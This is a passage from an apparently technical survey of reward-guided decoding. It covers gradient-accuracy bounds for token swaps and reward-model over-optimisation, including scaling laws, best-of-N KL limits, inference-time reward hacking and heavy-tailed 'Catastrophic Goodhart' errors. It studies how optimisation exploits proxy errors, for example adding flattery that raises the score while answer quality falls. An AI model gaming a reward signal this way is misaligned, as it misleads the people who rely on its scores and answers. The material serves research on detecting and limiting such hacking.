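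The bound guarantees an improvement only when the predicted gain is larger than L, the largest possible error for one swap. With L = 0.5, a swap with a predicted gain of 0.8 gains at least 0.3, while a swap with a predicted gain of 0.4 could do anything from losing 0.1 to gaining 0.9. If each of k swaps has a predicted gain above L, their total exceeds kL, so making all of them at once also raises the reward.

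L has to hold along the whole line between the two responses, including the soft points. For a reward model with billions of parameters, any provable L would probably be too large for the bound to guarantee anything. The bound still shows that accuracy depends on curvature and on how many tokens change together.

### Four small landscapes

The following examples range from a reward for which the prediction is exact to one that has no gradient at all.

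| Reward | Change to the response | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Replace two tokens worth 1 each with tokens worth 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Agreement | Replace one of two mismatched words | 1 | 1 |
| Agreement | Replace both mismatched words | 2 | 0 |
| Saturated sigmoid | Make one swap that raises the raw score from −6 to 0 | 0.015 | 0.498 |
| Pass/fail checker | Fix the only remaining error | No gradient | 1 |

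An additive reward, such as a count of preferred words, gives each token at each position a fixed value and adds up the values. The gradient is the same everywhere, so L = 0 and the prediction is exact for any number of swaps. One backward pass is enough to find the best token at every position. GenARM's reward is also a sum over tokens, but each term depends on the tokens before it, so the reward is not additive in this sense.

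The agreement reward depends on two words matching. Let the first word be "dog" with probability p and "dogs" otherwise, and let the second be "runs" with probability q and "run" otherwise. A grammatical pair earns 1 and an ungrammatical pair earns 0, so the expected reward is

R = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

At p = 1 and q = 0 the text is "dog run". The gradient correctly predicts a gain of 1 for changing only the first word, which gives "dogs run", or only the second, which gives "dog runs". It predicts a gain of 2 for changing both, but the result, "dogs runs", has a reward of 0. The gradient at each position equals the other position's one-hot vector, so it changes by as much as the response does and L = 1. The error bound for two swaps is therefore 2, which equals the actual error.

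At p = q = 0.5 the slopes 2q − 1 and 2p − 1 are both zero, so exact gradient ascent that starts there never moves, even though two of the four possible pairs earn full reward. The point is a saddle, because raising both p and q to 0.6 increases the reward from 0.50 to 0.52, while raising one to 0.6 and lowering the other to 0.4 decreases it to 0.48. Straight-through sampling would move in a random direction that depends on the pair it draws. If it draws "dog runs", the gradient favours both of those words. If it draws "dog run", the gradient favours "dogs" and "runs".

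In the third example, the reward is σ(s), the logistic function of a raw score s. At s = −6 the slope is about 0.0025. If the raw score is linear between two tokens and a swap raises it by 6, the predicted gain is 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015, but the reward rises from 0.002 to 0.5. The prediction has the right sign but is about 34 times too small. Using s itself as the reward removes the problem and leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. Standard reward models already output a raw score, so saturation mainly affects people who use a classifier's probability as the reward. Rescaling the gradient would also help if the reward were the only term in the objective, but a likelihood term keeps its full gradient and dominates the search wherever σ is flat.

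Pass/fail checkers, such as unit tests for code, run on finished text and return 0 or 1. They define no reward between tokens. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule-based rewards used for mathematics as sparse and non-differentiable, and instead measures how each token affects the language model's own answer probabilities.

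One could smooth a checker by computing the probability of passing when the token at each position is sampled independently, but the result is often almost flat. If ten tokens must all be correct and each has probability 0.5, the probability of passing is about 0.001 and its slope with respect to any one token's probability is about 0.002. If two tokens are certainly wrong, no single swap can make the response pass, so every slope is exactly zero. A network trained to predict whether a response passes can have larger slopes because it can give partial credit. The search then follows the network's estimates of partial credit, including the mistaken ones.

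### Smoothness and the speed of sampling

Grathwohl and colleagues proved a link between the same constant L and the efficiency of a search. Their sampler, Gibbs With Gradients, draws from a distribution proportional to exp f(x) by swapping the value of one variable at a time. It computes the predicted change in f, Δ, for every swap and draws one with probability proportional to exp(Δ/2). A Metropolis–Hastings test then sometimes rejects the swap, so that the samples follow the intended distribution in the long run. Inaccurate predictions therefore slow the sampler but don't change the distribution it converges to.

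An ideal version would use the true changes in f. Grathwohl and colleagues compare the two samplers by their spectral gap, which measures how quickly a sampler forgets its starting point. If the gradient of f is L-Lipschitz, the gradient version has at least c times the spectral gap of the ideal one, where

c = exp(−LD²/2)

and D is the largest distance the sampler can move in one step. For a one-hot swap D² = 2, so c = e^(−L). This is 0.90 for L = 0.1, 0.37 for L = 1 and 0.007 for L = 5. In their worked example, a grid of weakly connected binary variables, c is 0.67 however large the grid is. The ideal sampler's cost per step grows with the number of variables, so a constant loss of efficiency is a good trade.

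In the tilted distribution, f is log π₀ + αr. If L₀ and Lᵣ are the Lipschitz constants of the gradients of log π₀ and r, the guarantee becomes exp(−L₀ − αLᵣ). With Lᵣ = 0.5, the reward's factor, exp(−αLᵣ), is 0.61 at α = 1, 0.37 at α = 2 and 0.007 at α = 10. The guarantee is a lower bound, so a real sampler may do much better. But it suggests that gradients become less dependable as the reward's weight α grows, because α multiplies the reward's curvature.

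Grathwohl and colleagues also compared their sampler, Gibbs With Gradients, with methods that move through a continuous relaxation and convert the result back at the end, as logit ascent does. They used restricted Boltzmann machines, small networks that model binary data, with up to 1,000 variables. The relaxation methods got worse as the number of variables grew, while Gibbs With Gradients did not. They attribute this to the relaxed distribution, which can have many separate peaks and require very small steps. Reward models for language are much larger and built differently, so the comparison shows only that relaxation can create difficulties that the discrete problem does not have.

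### Peaks and starting points

First-order predictions can be equally far off on two landscapes but err in opposite directions. If the reward is concave, meaning its graph lies below all its tangents, the prediction is never too low. A swap predicted to lower the reward will therefore lower it, but a predicted gain may be false. If the reward is convex, meaning its graph lies above all its tangents, the prediction is never too high, so every predicted gain is real. The sigmoid is convex for negative scores, which is why the prediction of 0.015 in the table was too low.

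A search can't get stuck on an inferior peak of a concave reward, but the peak may not be a real token. Let x be the share of token B in a mixture of A and B, and let the reward be x(1 − x) + 0.1x. The reward is 0 for token A and 0.1 for token B, but it peaks at 0.30 when x = 0.55. Convex rewards always reach their maximum at real text but can have many local maxima, so only a linear reward avoids both problems.

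The agreement reward becomes a simple example of a bad local maximum if "dogs run" earns 2 and "dog runs" still earns 1:

R = pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q)

Starting from "dog runs", either single swap loses 1, so the predicted effect of making both is a loss of 2, but making both actually gains 1. The slope for p is 3q − 2, and the slope for q is 3p − 2. A search with small steps climbs to "dog runs" if it starts at p = q = 0.7, but reaches the better "dogs run" if it starts at p = q = 0.6. The outcome therefore depends on the base model's initial probabilities. SEA starts at random, so it could end at either sentence.

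Long responses probably contain many local maxima of this kind. Changing an answer from yes to no improves it only if the reasons change too, and making a paragraph more formal requires dozens of coordinated swaps. Each swap may lower the reward when made alone. Gradients are better suited to independent corrections, such as replacing a wrong date that the rest of the text does not mention.

### Rewards at the end and rewards along the way

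Most reward models score the complete response at its last token. The gradient still reaches every position, because the last token's hidden state depends on all the earlier tokens. But the prediction for swapping an early token assumes that the later tokens stay the same. In the agreement example, replacing "dog" in "dog runs" is predicted to lower the reward by 1. If the base model rewrote the second word to match the new first one, the swap would raise the reward by 1.

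A reward for partial responses could account for this. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) defines the desirable score for a partial response as the expected final reward given the tokens so far. A model with this property would score "dogs" by its likely continuations. But the paper's measurements show that standard reward models are largely incoherent until near the end of the response, so reading their scores early doesn't solve the problem. This supports Xu and colleagues' criticism of partial scores.

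Breaking the final reward into smaller parts doesn't by itself make its gradient more usable. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* writes the final reward as an initial value plus the change in score at each token. The total is still the final reward, so it has the same gradient with respect to the full response. Intermediate scores help only if the decoder uses them before it chooses the later tokens.

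*Grad2Reward* (2026) computes token-level rewards by differentiating the log-probability of a judge model's decision with respect to each token's embedding and multiplying the result by that embedding. Under a first-order approximation, these products add up to the difference between the judge's score for the actual response and its score when every embedding is zero. Setting every embedding to zero is a very large change, and the swap-error bound gives little reason to expect a linear approximation to be accurate over it. The products may still be useful for ranking tokens in training, but they do not predict the effect of any particular token replacement.

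*TDRM* (2025) measures smoothness along a chain of reasoning. It divides the change in score between adjacent steps by a cosine-based distance between the model's hidden states at those steps, then averages the results. A low value means the score does not jump as the response gets longer. A low value does not limit L, because the measure compares successive parts of one text, while a swap replaces one token with another in the same place.

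### Why accurate scores do not guarantee an accurate gradient

The discussion of EntRGi included a reward that was correct at two real tokens but sloped away from the better one. Benchmarks would not detect this fault, because they score only real text. Let x again be the share of token B in a mixture with token A. For any number c, the functions

R(x) and R(x) + cx(1 − x)

have the same values at x = 0 and x = 1. Their slopes at x = 0 differ by c.

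The same construction works for whole responses. One can add a term cₜₖxₜₖ(1 − xₜₖ) for each token k at each position t. These terms are all zero on real text, but suitable constants cₜₖ can produce any set of predicted gains at a chosen response. Two reward functions could therefore agree on all real text, so that best-of-N would choose the same response with either, and still send a gradient search in opposite directions.

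A large discrepancy requires large curvature, because the second derivative of cx(1 − x) is −2c. If L is known to be small, the scores of neighbouring responses do constrain the gradient, since each predicted gain must be within L of the true one. Trained networks are probably much smoother than the worst functions one could construct. But a ranking benchmark measures neither L nor the gradient, so high accuracy on it does not show that a reward model is suitable for gradient-guided decoding.

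One way to extend the reward to soft points is to take the expected reward when each position draws its token independently from its probabilities. This expected reward is linear in each position's probabilities, so its gradient correctly predicts the effect of every single-token swap. The agreement reward is an instance of this extension. However, computing the gradient at a real response means scoring all ten million neighbours. A reward model that reads soft tokens computes some other function with the same values on text. Grathwohl and colleagues note that many continuous functions can correspond to one discrete distribution, and recommend choosing the one whose gradient has the smallest Lipschitz constant. Users of an existing reward model cannot make that choice, because its architecture and weights fix the function.

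Embeddings add another restriction, because all the predictions at a position come from one gradient vector. That vector has at most a few thousand entries in typical models, while the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens. If the current token's embedding lies exactly halfway between those of two alternatives, the predicted gains for the alternatives are g and −g for any reward model. When both alternatives are better than the current token, at least one prediction must be wrong, and more preference data can't fix this unless the embeddings change.

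Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 rank three tokens in the same order as 0, 1 and 2, but give a gradient one hundred times smaller. The squared length of the gradient is Σ pᵢ²(rᵢ − J)². Since no probability exceeds 1, this is at most Σ pᵢ(rᵢ − J)², the variance of the reward. So when the model's likely responses have nearly equal rewards, the objective must be nearly flat.

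*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) links low reward variance to a flat objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The result concerns training, where updates change a language model's weights and the objective averages over the responses the model samples. It also applies to decoding when a search uses the exact expected reward for one prompt, as the inequality shows. It does not directly cover straight-through gradients, which use the slope of the reward network at one response. That slope can be steep even if all the likely responses have similar scores.

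Low reward variance can have two causes. If the reward model compresses its scores, multiplying them by a constant restores the gradient. If the base model puts almost all its probability on a few similar responses, better but improbable responses still have tiny gradients after the scores are multiplied.

### What researchers have measured

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare a reward model's token gradients with the actual changes in reward when tokens are swapped. Researchers could easily test this by computing the predicted gains for swaps in a set of responses, making the swaps, scoring the new texts and reporting how often the predicted and actual changes have the same sign. Repeating the test with two, four or eight simultaneous swaps would show how quickly the predictions fail. The existing evidence comes from training methods and from studies of hidden states.

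Li and colleagues ran the closest test. They took 500 solutions to mathematics problems and, at each token, substituted the language model's second choice, let the model finish the solution and checked whether the final answer changed between correct and incorrect. They then ranked the tokens by entropy, by gradient and by the effect of masking each one. Gradient scores identified more of the tokens that changed the outcome than entropy did, and masking identified the most. This is encouraging, but the gradient came from the language model's own distribution over answers, not from a reward model. The scores were also unsigned, so they could show that a token mattered but not whether replacing it would help.

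Hu and colleagues use reward-model gradients in DATC, a modification of GRPO. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt and normally gives every token in a response equal credit. DATC gives more credit to tokens whose update should, according to the gradient, increase the reward. Starting from Qwen3-14B-Base, the model trained with DATC won 49.6% of comparisons with reference answers on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, while the model trained with GRPO won 37.4%. When they shuffled the credit among the tokens of each response, DATC's win rate fell to 32.6%, so the gradient must contain some information about individual positions.

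Hu and colleagues also compared two predictions of how much DATC's update would improve on GRPO's. The first treats every logit as independent, and the second uses the actual change in the shared weights. The rank correlation between the two predictions was 0.62 over 100 batches. However, both come from the same first-order gradient, so they could agree and still be wrong about the reward of the new text. Hu and colleagues never check this by replacing a token and scoring the result.

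Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's influence as the drop in reward when a padding token replaces it. They estimate this drop with the swap formula, using a process reward model that scores each step of a solution, and use the estimates to divide each step's reward among its tokens. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with this method averaged 53.8% accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.6% when every token in a step received the same reward.

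These results used only the size of each estimate. Including the sign, so that tokens with a negative estimate lost credit, lowered accuracy to 52.6%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the positive and negative terms were unbalanced. Incorrect signs would also lower accuracy, and their experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations. Hu and colleagues found that direction was essential. When they used the vectors' lengths but ignored the angle between them, the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 1.5%. The two methods turn gradients into credit so differently that neither result shows how often the sign of a predicted swap is correct, and a gradient search depends on that sign.

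Studies of hidden states do compare first-order predictions with true effects, by replacing or rescaling an internal vector and running the rest of the network. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) did this for two robot-control models and found that the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.09 for π0.5. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) shrank hidden states in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and found that the typical effect was within about 10% of the prediction. That experiment covered only eight solutions, and shrinking a vector is a gentler change than replacing one word with another. The two papers suggest that accuracy varies greatly between networks, so each reward model would need its own test.

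*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examines where such errors come from. For a modest change δ, the error is δᵀHδ/2 plus a smaller remainder, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times that of the component they had changed, with almost no correlation between the two. One therefore can't judge a reward model's smoothness from its individual layers.

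One proposed check is to divide the size of the second-order term, δᵀHδ/2, by the size of the first-order prediction. A ratio near 1 means curvature may cancel or reverse the predicted change. For the double swap in the original agreement example, the first-order prediction is 2 and the second-order term is −2, so the ratio is exactly 1. Adding the two terms gives the correct gain of 0.

This correction takes about three times as long as a single backward pass. For a particular token swap, one forward pass of the reward model on the new text is faster and gives the exact change in score. A search that checks its swaps this way needs the gradient only to rank some good candidates near the top. That is a much weaker requirement than predicting every gain to within L, and a reward model might meet it even where its landscape is far from linear.

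## When a rising score stops meaning a better answer

Scoring each candidate swap directly ensures that the reward rises, but the answer may still get worse because the reward model only estimates quality. A search can end in text that the base model would hardly ever write, or in fluent text that the reward model overrates.

### Improbable text and overrated text

Drift moves the response away from text that is probable under the base model, for example into broken grammar or strings of unrelated words. The usual measures of drift are the base model's average log-probability per token and the perplexity, which is the exponential of minus that average. An average of −1 gives a perplexity of 2.7, and an average of −6 gives 403. Some prompts call for rarer words than others, so the best comparison is with the base model's ordinary answers to the same prompt.

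Perplexity can't detect an error in a fluent answer, because a padded reply or a well-written but incorrect proof may be the kind of text the base model often produces. Finding these errors takes information from outside the reward model. One source is an independent judge such as LMUnit, whose score dropped slightly after EntRGi's fifth gradient step. But a judge that shares training data or a base model with the reward model may also share its mistakes. Checking the answer directly, as with the result of a calculation, avoids this problem, but it is possible only for some tasks, and a correct result doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound.

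Drift usually also involves an error in the reward model. If the reward model gave garbled text low scores, the search would move away from it, but the reward model's training data contains few such strings.

### Splitting the gradient into truth and error

Suppose that true quality, like the reward, is a smooth function of the response's continuous form. Let g be its gradient and let e be the gradient of the reward model's error, so that the reward gradient is g + e. A small step of size η along g + e changes

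true quality by η(|g|² + g·e)

the score by η|g + e|²

The change in score is never negative, whatever e is. The table gives both changes in units of η|g|².

| Error gradient e | Change in true quality | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 1 |
| At right angles to g, three times as long | 1 | 10 |
| Opposite to g, half as long | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Opposite to g, twice as long | −1 | 1 |

When the error e is at right angles to the quality gradient g and three times as long, the score rises ten units for each unit that quality rises. The answer still improves, but the step is about 3.2 times (√10) as long as it would be without the error, and most of it is in directions that have no first-order effect on quality.

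An error this large can build up from small errors in many directions. If a response has 100 tokens and each embedding has 2,000 entries, the gradient has 200,000 entries. An error of size s in each entry then produces an error vector of length about 447s. If the signs of the errors are unrelated to g, this vector will be almost at right angles to g, with a typical cosine of about 0.002. Real errors are less random than this, since reward models can have consistent biases, such as a preference for long answers.

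Errors that are harmless at the start can become harmful as the search continues. Let x be the amount of detail in an answer and y the amount of flattery, and suppose that

true quality = x − x²/2 − y²/90

score = x − x²/2 + 3y

At x = y = 0, the true gradient is (1, 0) and the error is (0, 3), as in the right-angle case. Let t be the number of small gradient steps multiplied by their size.

| t | True quality | Score |
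|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 9.4 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 18.5 |
| 3 | −0.40 | 27.5 |

Quality peaks just before t = 1. By then the answer has most of the detail it needs, so g has become small, but flattery still raises the score as much as before. The harm from flattery grows with the square of the amount of flattery and eventually exceeds the gain from detail. The score keeps rising almost linearly, so it doesn't show that quality has peaked.

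### Why ascent finds errors faster than sampling

Best-of-N also tends to select responses that the reward model overrates, just as the winner of an auction tends to be a bidder who overestimated the item's value (the winner's curse). But every candidate comes from the base model, so best-of-N can exploit the reward model's errors only in directions in which the base model's responses vary.

In the right-angle example, suppose that g lies entirely within those directions but only one ninth of |e|² comes from them. If responses vary equally in each of these directions, selecting among small variations raises the score by two units for each unit of quality. Gradient ascent also follows the rest of e, even in directions where no sample has varied, and raises the score by ten units for each unit of quality.

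Image generation provides some evidence that reward errors are concentrated in such directions. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) reports that image reward models are generally overly sensitive to fine, high-frequency patterns. When a gradient method ran for 30 steps to raise the score from the reward model PickScore, it added unnatural noise to textured areas instead of changing the picture's content.

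For text, the factor pᵢ in the logit gradient gives some protection because it keeps the gradient small for improbable tokens. This protection weakens if an improbable token's logit keeps rising, since pᵢ rises with it.

### How far best-of-N can move

The KL divergence from the base model measures how far best-of-N can move the distribution of responses. Rank all responses by score, and let u be the fraction of the base model's probability that lies below a given response. If there are no ties, a single sample has u spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the best of N samples has density Nu^(N−1). The divergence is therefore

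∫₀¹ Nu^(N−1) log(Nu^(N−1)) du = log N − (N−1)/N

For N = 64, this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. It is 5.9 nats for N = 1,000 and 10 nats for N = 60,000. In general, the formula is an upper bound, because ties reduce the divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives another bound from the probabilities of individual responses. If the base model has only two possible responses, each with probability one half, that bound never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats.

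If the base model writes gibberish once in a million responses, best-of-64 returns it at most 64 times in a million. Gradient ascent has no such limit and could return gibberish every time.

A large divergence doesn't prove that text has drifted, however. Greedy decoding always returns the same response y, so its divergence from the base model is −log π₀(y | x). For 100 tokens with a typical probability of 0.7 each, that is 36 nats, even though the text is fluent. Divergence is useful for measuring how far one method has moved from the base model, but it is a poor way to compare sampling with a search that returns a single answer.

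### The first fitted curves and what followed

Much of the later work builds on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's responses against each proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

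The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted curves were

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes the later loss. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000.

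Larger proxies had a smaller β, so over-optimizing against them reduced the gold score less. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A language model five times as large reached its peak gold score at almost the same divergence. In reinforcement learning, adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

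Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N, both to raise the gold score and to lower it again through over-optimisation. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the curves were more alike, though reinforcement learning had a lower gold score at first and eventually a higher one. A more powerful optimiser is not necessarily worse if it stops in time. Neither method's formula has an established equivalent for logit ascent.

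Gao and colleagues also explain why random error alone can't account for the decline. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, expected quality rises in a straight line with the score. When quality and noise have equal variance, expected quality rises half as much as the score. Expected quality never falls under this model, so they attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. A proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops being useful.

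The gold score is also a model's output, so these experiments can't detect the gold model's errors about human preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) instead used win rates judged by GPT-4, for methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d had a similar error, so the rise and fall are better established than the exact shape of the curve.

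Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. Its experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold reward that best-of-N could reach grew roughly as √log M, where M is the number of training comparisons. As M rises from 600 to 300,000, √log M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well (R² was 0.990, against 0.992 for √log M), but statistical tests favoured √log M for the larger proxies.

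Their theory puts a ceiling on the improvement in true quality:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of true quality and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a prompt. For best-of-64, the K term gives a ceiling of 2.5σ. A perfect reward model would gain about 2.3σ on average, so the bound is fairly tight. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the base model can't raise the ceiling. The theorem doesn't imply that quality then falls. It also assumes that each response's quality is an independent draw from a normal distribution, so comparing some responses provides no information about the others. Real reward models generalise from one response to another, so the measured trend is more persuasive than the derivation.

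### Finding the turning point at inference time

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) study methods that sample several responses and use a proxy reward to select one. They define the hacking threshold as the point beyond which true reward falls while proxy reward and KL divergence keep growing. Their main theorem is that as the number of samples, N, increases, the expected true reward only rises, only falls, or changes direction exactly once.

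They claim this for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The expected true reward from best-of-N is then 0.40 for N = 1, 0.61 for N = 3, 0.05 for N = 45 and 0.63 for N = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The conclusion does hold for best-of-N if quality rises with the proxy score up to some point and falls after it. Even then, the expected true reward can keep rising with N, so the theorem doesn't show that over-optimisation is inevitable, although its title suggests it does.

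If there is a single peak, a developer can locate it from a sample of responses that have both proxy and true scores. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, does this for best-of-N and for a softer version that draws one of the N candidates with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). They tested it on 60,000 responses to one prompt, with an artificial proxy that was wrong only about the highest-scoring responses. Even with just the top 5% faulty, the softer method achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N from around N = 50. At that N, best-of-N picks a response from the faulty 5% in 92% of cases.

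Khalaf and colleagues also trained proxy reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. Where over-optimisation appeared, tuning N or λ avoided it. But when the proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, it was best to ignore the proxy and sample from the base model. These proxies are too small for the results to show much about how often current reward models fail. HedgeTune also needs true scores for calibration, or at least scores from a more expensive judge.

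Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the damage using ε², the reward model's average squared error on the base model's samples. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of each response by some weight w. These weights average 1 and never exceed N, so the average of w² is at most N. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the selected responses is then at most

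√(Nε²)

With ε = 0.1 and N = 64, the limit is 0.8, eight times the typical error on ordinary samples. This is a worst case, but Huang and colleagues construct examples in which the loss grows at about this rate. The other part of their bound shrinks roughly as 1/N, because more samples make a good response more likely to be among them. The best N balances the two parts. Logit ascent has no comparable limit on w, so a small ε on ordinary samples doesn't limit the error on the response the search returns.

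They tested best-of-N on questions with checkable answers, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 samples per question. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the base model for GSM8K (school mathematics), parts of MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) and MATH (harder mathematics).

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 ± 1.1 | −5.6 ± 5.5 | 3.3 ± 4.0 |
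| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 7.6 ± 6.1 | 15.4 ± 4.3 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 25.4 ± 6.1 | 41.7 ± 4.4 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 16.2 ± 6.4 | 21.7 ± 4.2 |

Accuracy clearly fell only with the smallest reward model on GSM8K. Since every candidate was sampled from the base model, the reward model must have overrated fluent but incorrect solutions. With the larger reward models, selecting from the same number of samples improved accuracy.

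Huang and colleagues propose an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, which accepts samples with probability proportional to max(r − λ, 0). Above λ, a response's weight grows linearly with its reward, rather than exponentially as in the tilted distribution, so a few extreme scores have less influence. They prove that the method's guarantee doesn't weaken as N increases. On GSM8K with the smallest reward model, it turned the 5.6% loss into a gain of 0.9 ± 0.9%. With Llama-RM, it did no better than best-of-N. They tuned the method's regularisation strength but kept N fixed at 8,192 for best-of-N, so some of its advantage may come from the tuning.

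### When a KL penalty is not enough

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a penalty on divergence can fail to limit over-optimisation if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. In the paper, the score is the true utility plus an error X. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that X exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t, so extreme errors are rare but more likely than under an exponential distribution.

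To exploit such errors, a policy can leave nearly all its behaviour unchanged and raise the probability of responses with an error above t to c/t. These responses then add at least c to the average score. The cost in divergence is approximately

(c/t) log[(c/t) / Pr(X > t)]

When c = 10 and t = 10,000, one response in a thousand has an extreme error. The policy's divergence from the base model is then about 0.01 nats if Pr(X > t) = 1/t², and about 10 nats if Pr(X > t) = e^(−t). A larger t brings the divergence towards zero in the first, heavy-tailed case but leaves it near 10 nats in the exponential case. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can therefore achieve a very high average score with almost no divergence. If true utility is light-tailed, its average hardly changes, because the policy rarely behaves differently from the base model.

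The same problem affects the tilted distribution. If the reward itself is heavy-tailed, the average of exp(αr) is infinite for every positive α, so the normalising constant Z(x) doesn't exist. When responses have limited length, the reward can't be heavy-tailed in this strict sense, but the tilted distribution could still put most of its probability on a few responses with extreme reward errors.

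Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility is unbounded above, then utility grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Light tails also help a search that uses a likelihood term. If the base model's rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, any response scoring t has probability below e^(−t²/2). Once t exceeds 2α, the log-probability penalty on that response is larger than the reward term αt.

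The measurements mostly suggest that the rewards have light tails. Rewards from Starling 7B-alpha looked roughly normally distributed on 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model. The rewards that a smaller Pythia-based model gave to random strings of tokens also looked roughly normal. The evidence from Starling's rewards for random strings was ambiguous.

Kwa and colleagues also used an optimiser to search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The highest-scoring sequence had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability was −1,340. That is a perplexity of about 24,000 over 133 tokens, which is a clear case of drift. Using the sequence in 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.02, so a KL penalty would easily discourage it.

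These results are reassuring about the reward models tested, but a sample of 16,000 responses gives little information about rarer events. Light-tailed rewards also suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. Gao and colleagues' results support this doubt, because the gold score would not have fallen if the errors had been independent and normal. The heavy-tail argument shows that harmful policies with low divergence exist, but not that training would find them.

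### The same failure in design and image generation

Engineers who optimise designs from existing data face the same difficulty. They train a network to predict a design's performance, then change the design by following the network's gradient. This tends to produce designs that the network overestimates. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) addresses this during training by running gradient ascent on the network's inputs and adding a regulariser that lowers the predicted scores of the resulting designs. The aim is to keep the network from overestimating unfamiliar designs near the training data.

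In terms of g and e, this training reduces the error in the directions that ascent would exploit. One could train a reward model for text in the same way, by penalising high scores for responses found through logit ascent. Without new labels, the penalty applies to real improvements as well as false ones, so it may also lower the scores of good responses. The method also changes the reward model's weights, so it can't be used when an existing model must stay as it is.

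In reward-guided image generation, the generator usually starts from a vector of Gaussian noise, and the search adjusts that noise to raise the reward. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024) gives an example in which the reward is the image's average brightness. After 50 gradient steps, the prompt "black duck" produced a white duck. The paper attributes such failures partly to noise vectors unlike those used in training, such as a vector of zeros.

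High probability alone is a poor test of whether a sample is typical. The Gaussian density is highest at the zero vector, but random noise almost never comes close to it, because a vector with many entries nearly always has a substantial length. Similarly, a response that repeats one phrase can have a much lower perplexity than a good answer, so unusually low perplexity can also be a warning sign.

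One common remedy penalises implausible noise. Hwang and Sung (2026), in *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, argue that the penalty may be too weak to stop the search from exploiting the reward, or so strong that it blocks real improvement. Their method instead transforms the gradient into frequencies, divides them into blocks of 16, and finds the nearest vector whose blocks all have the statistics expected of white noise. In each block, the magnitudes must add up to about 14.2 and their squares to 16. The optimiser uses this vector in place of the gradient, so no frequency band can dominate the update. This addresses the sensitivity to fine patterns that *Spectral Evolution Search* describes.

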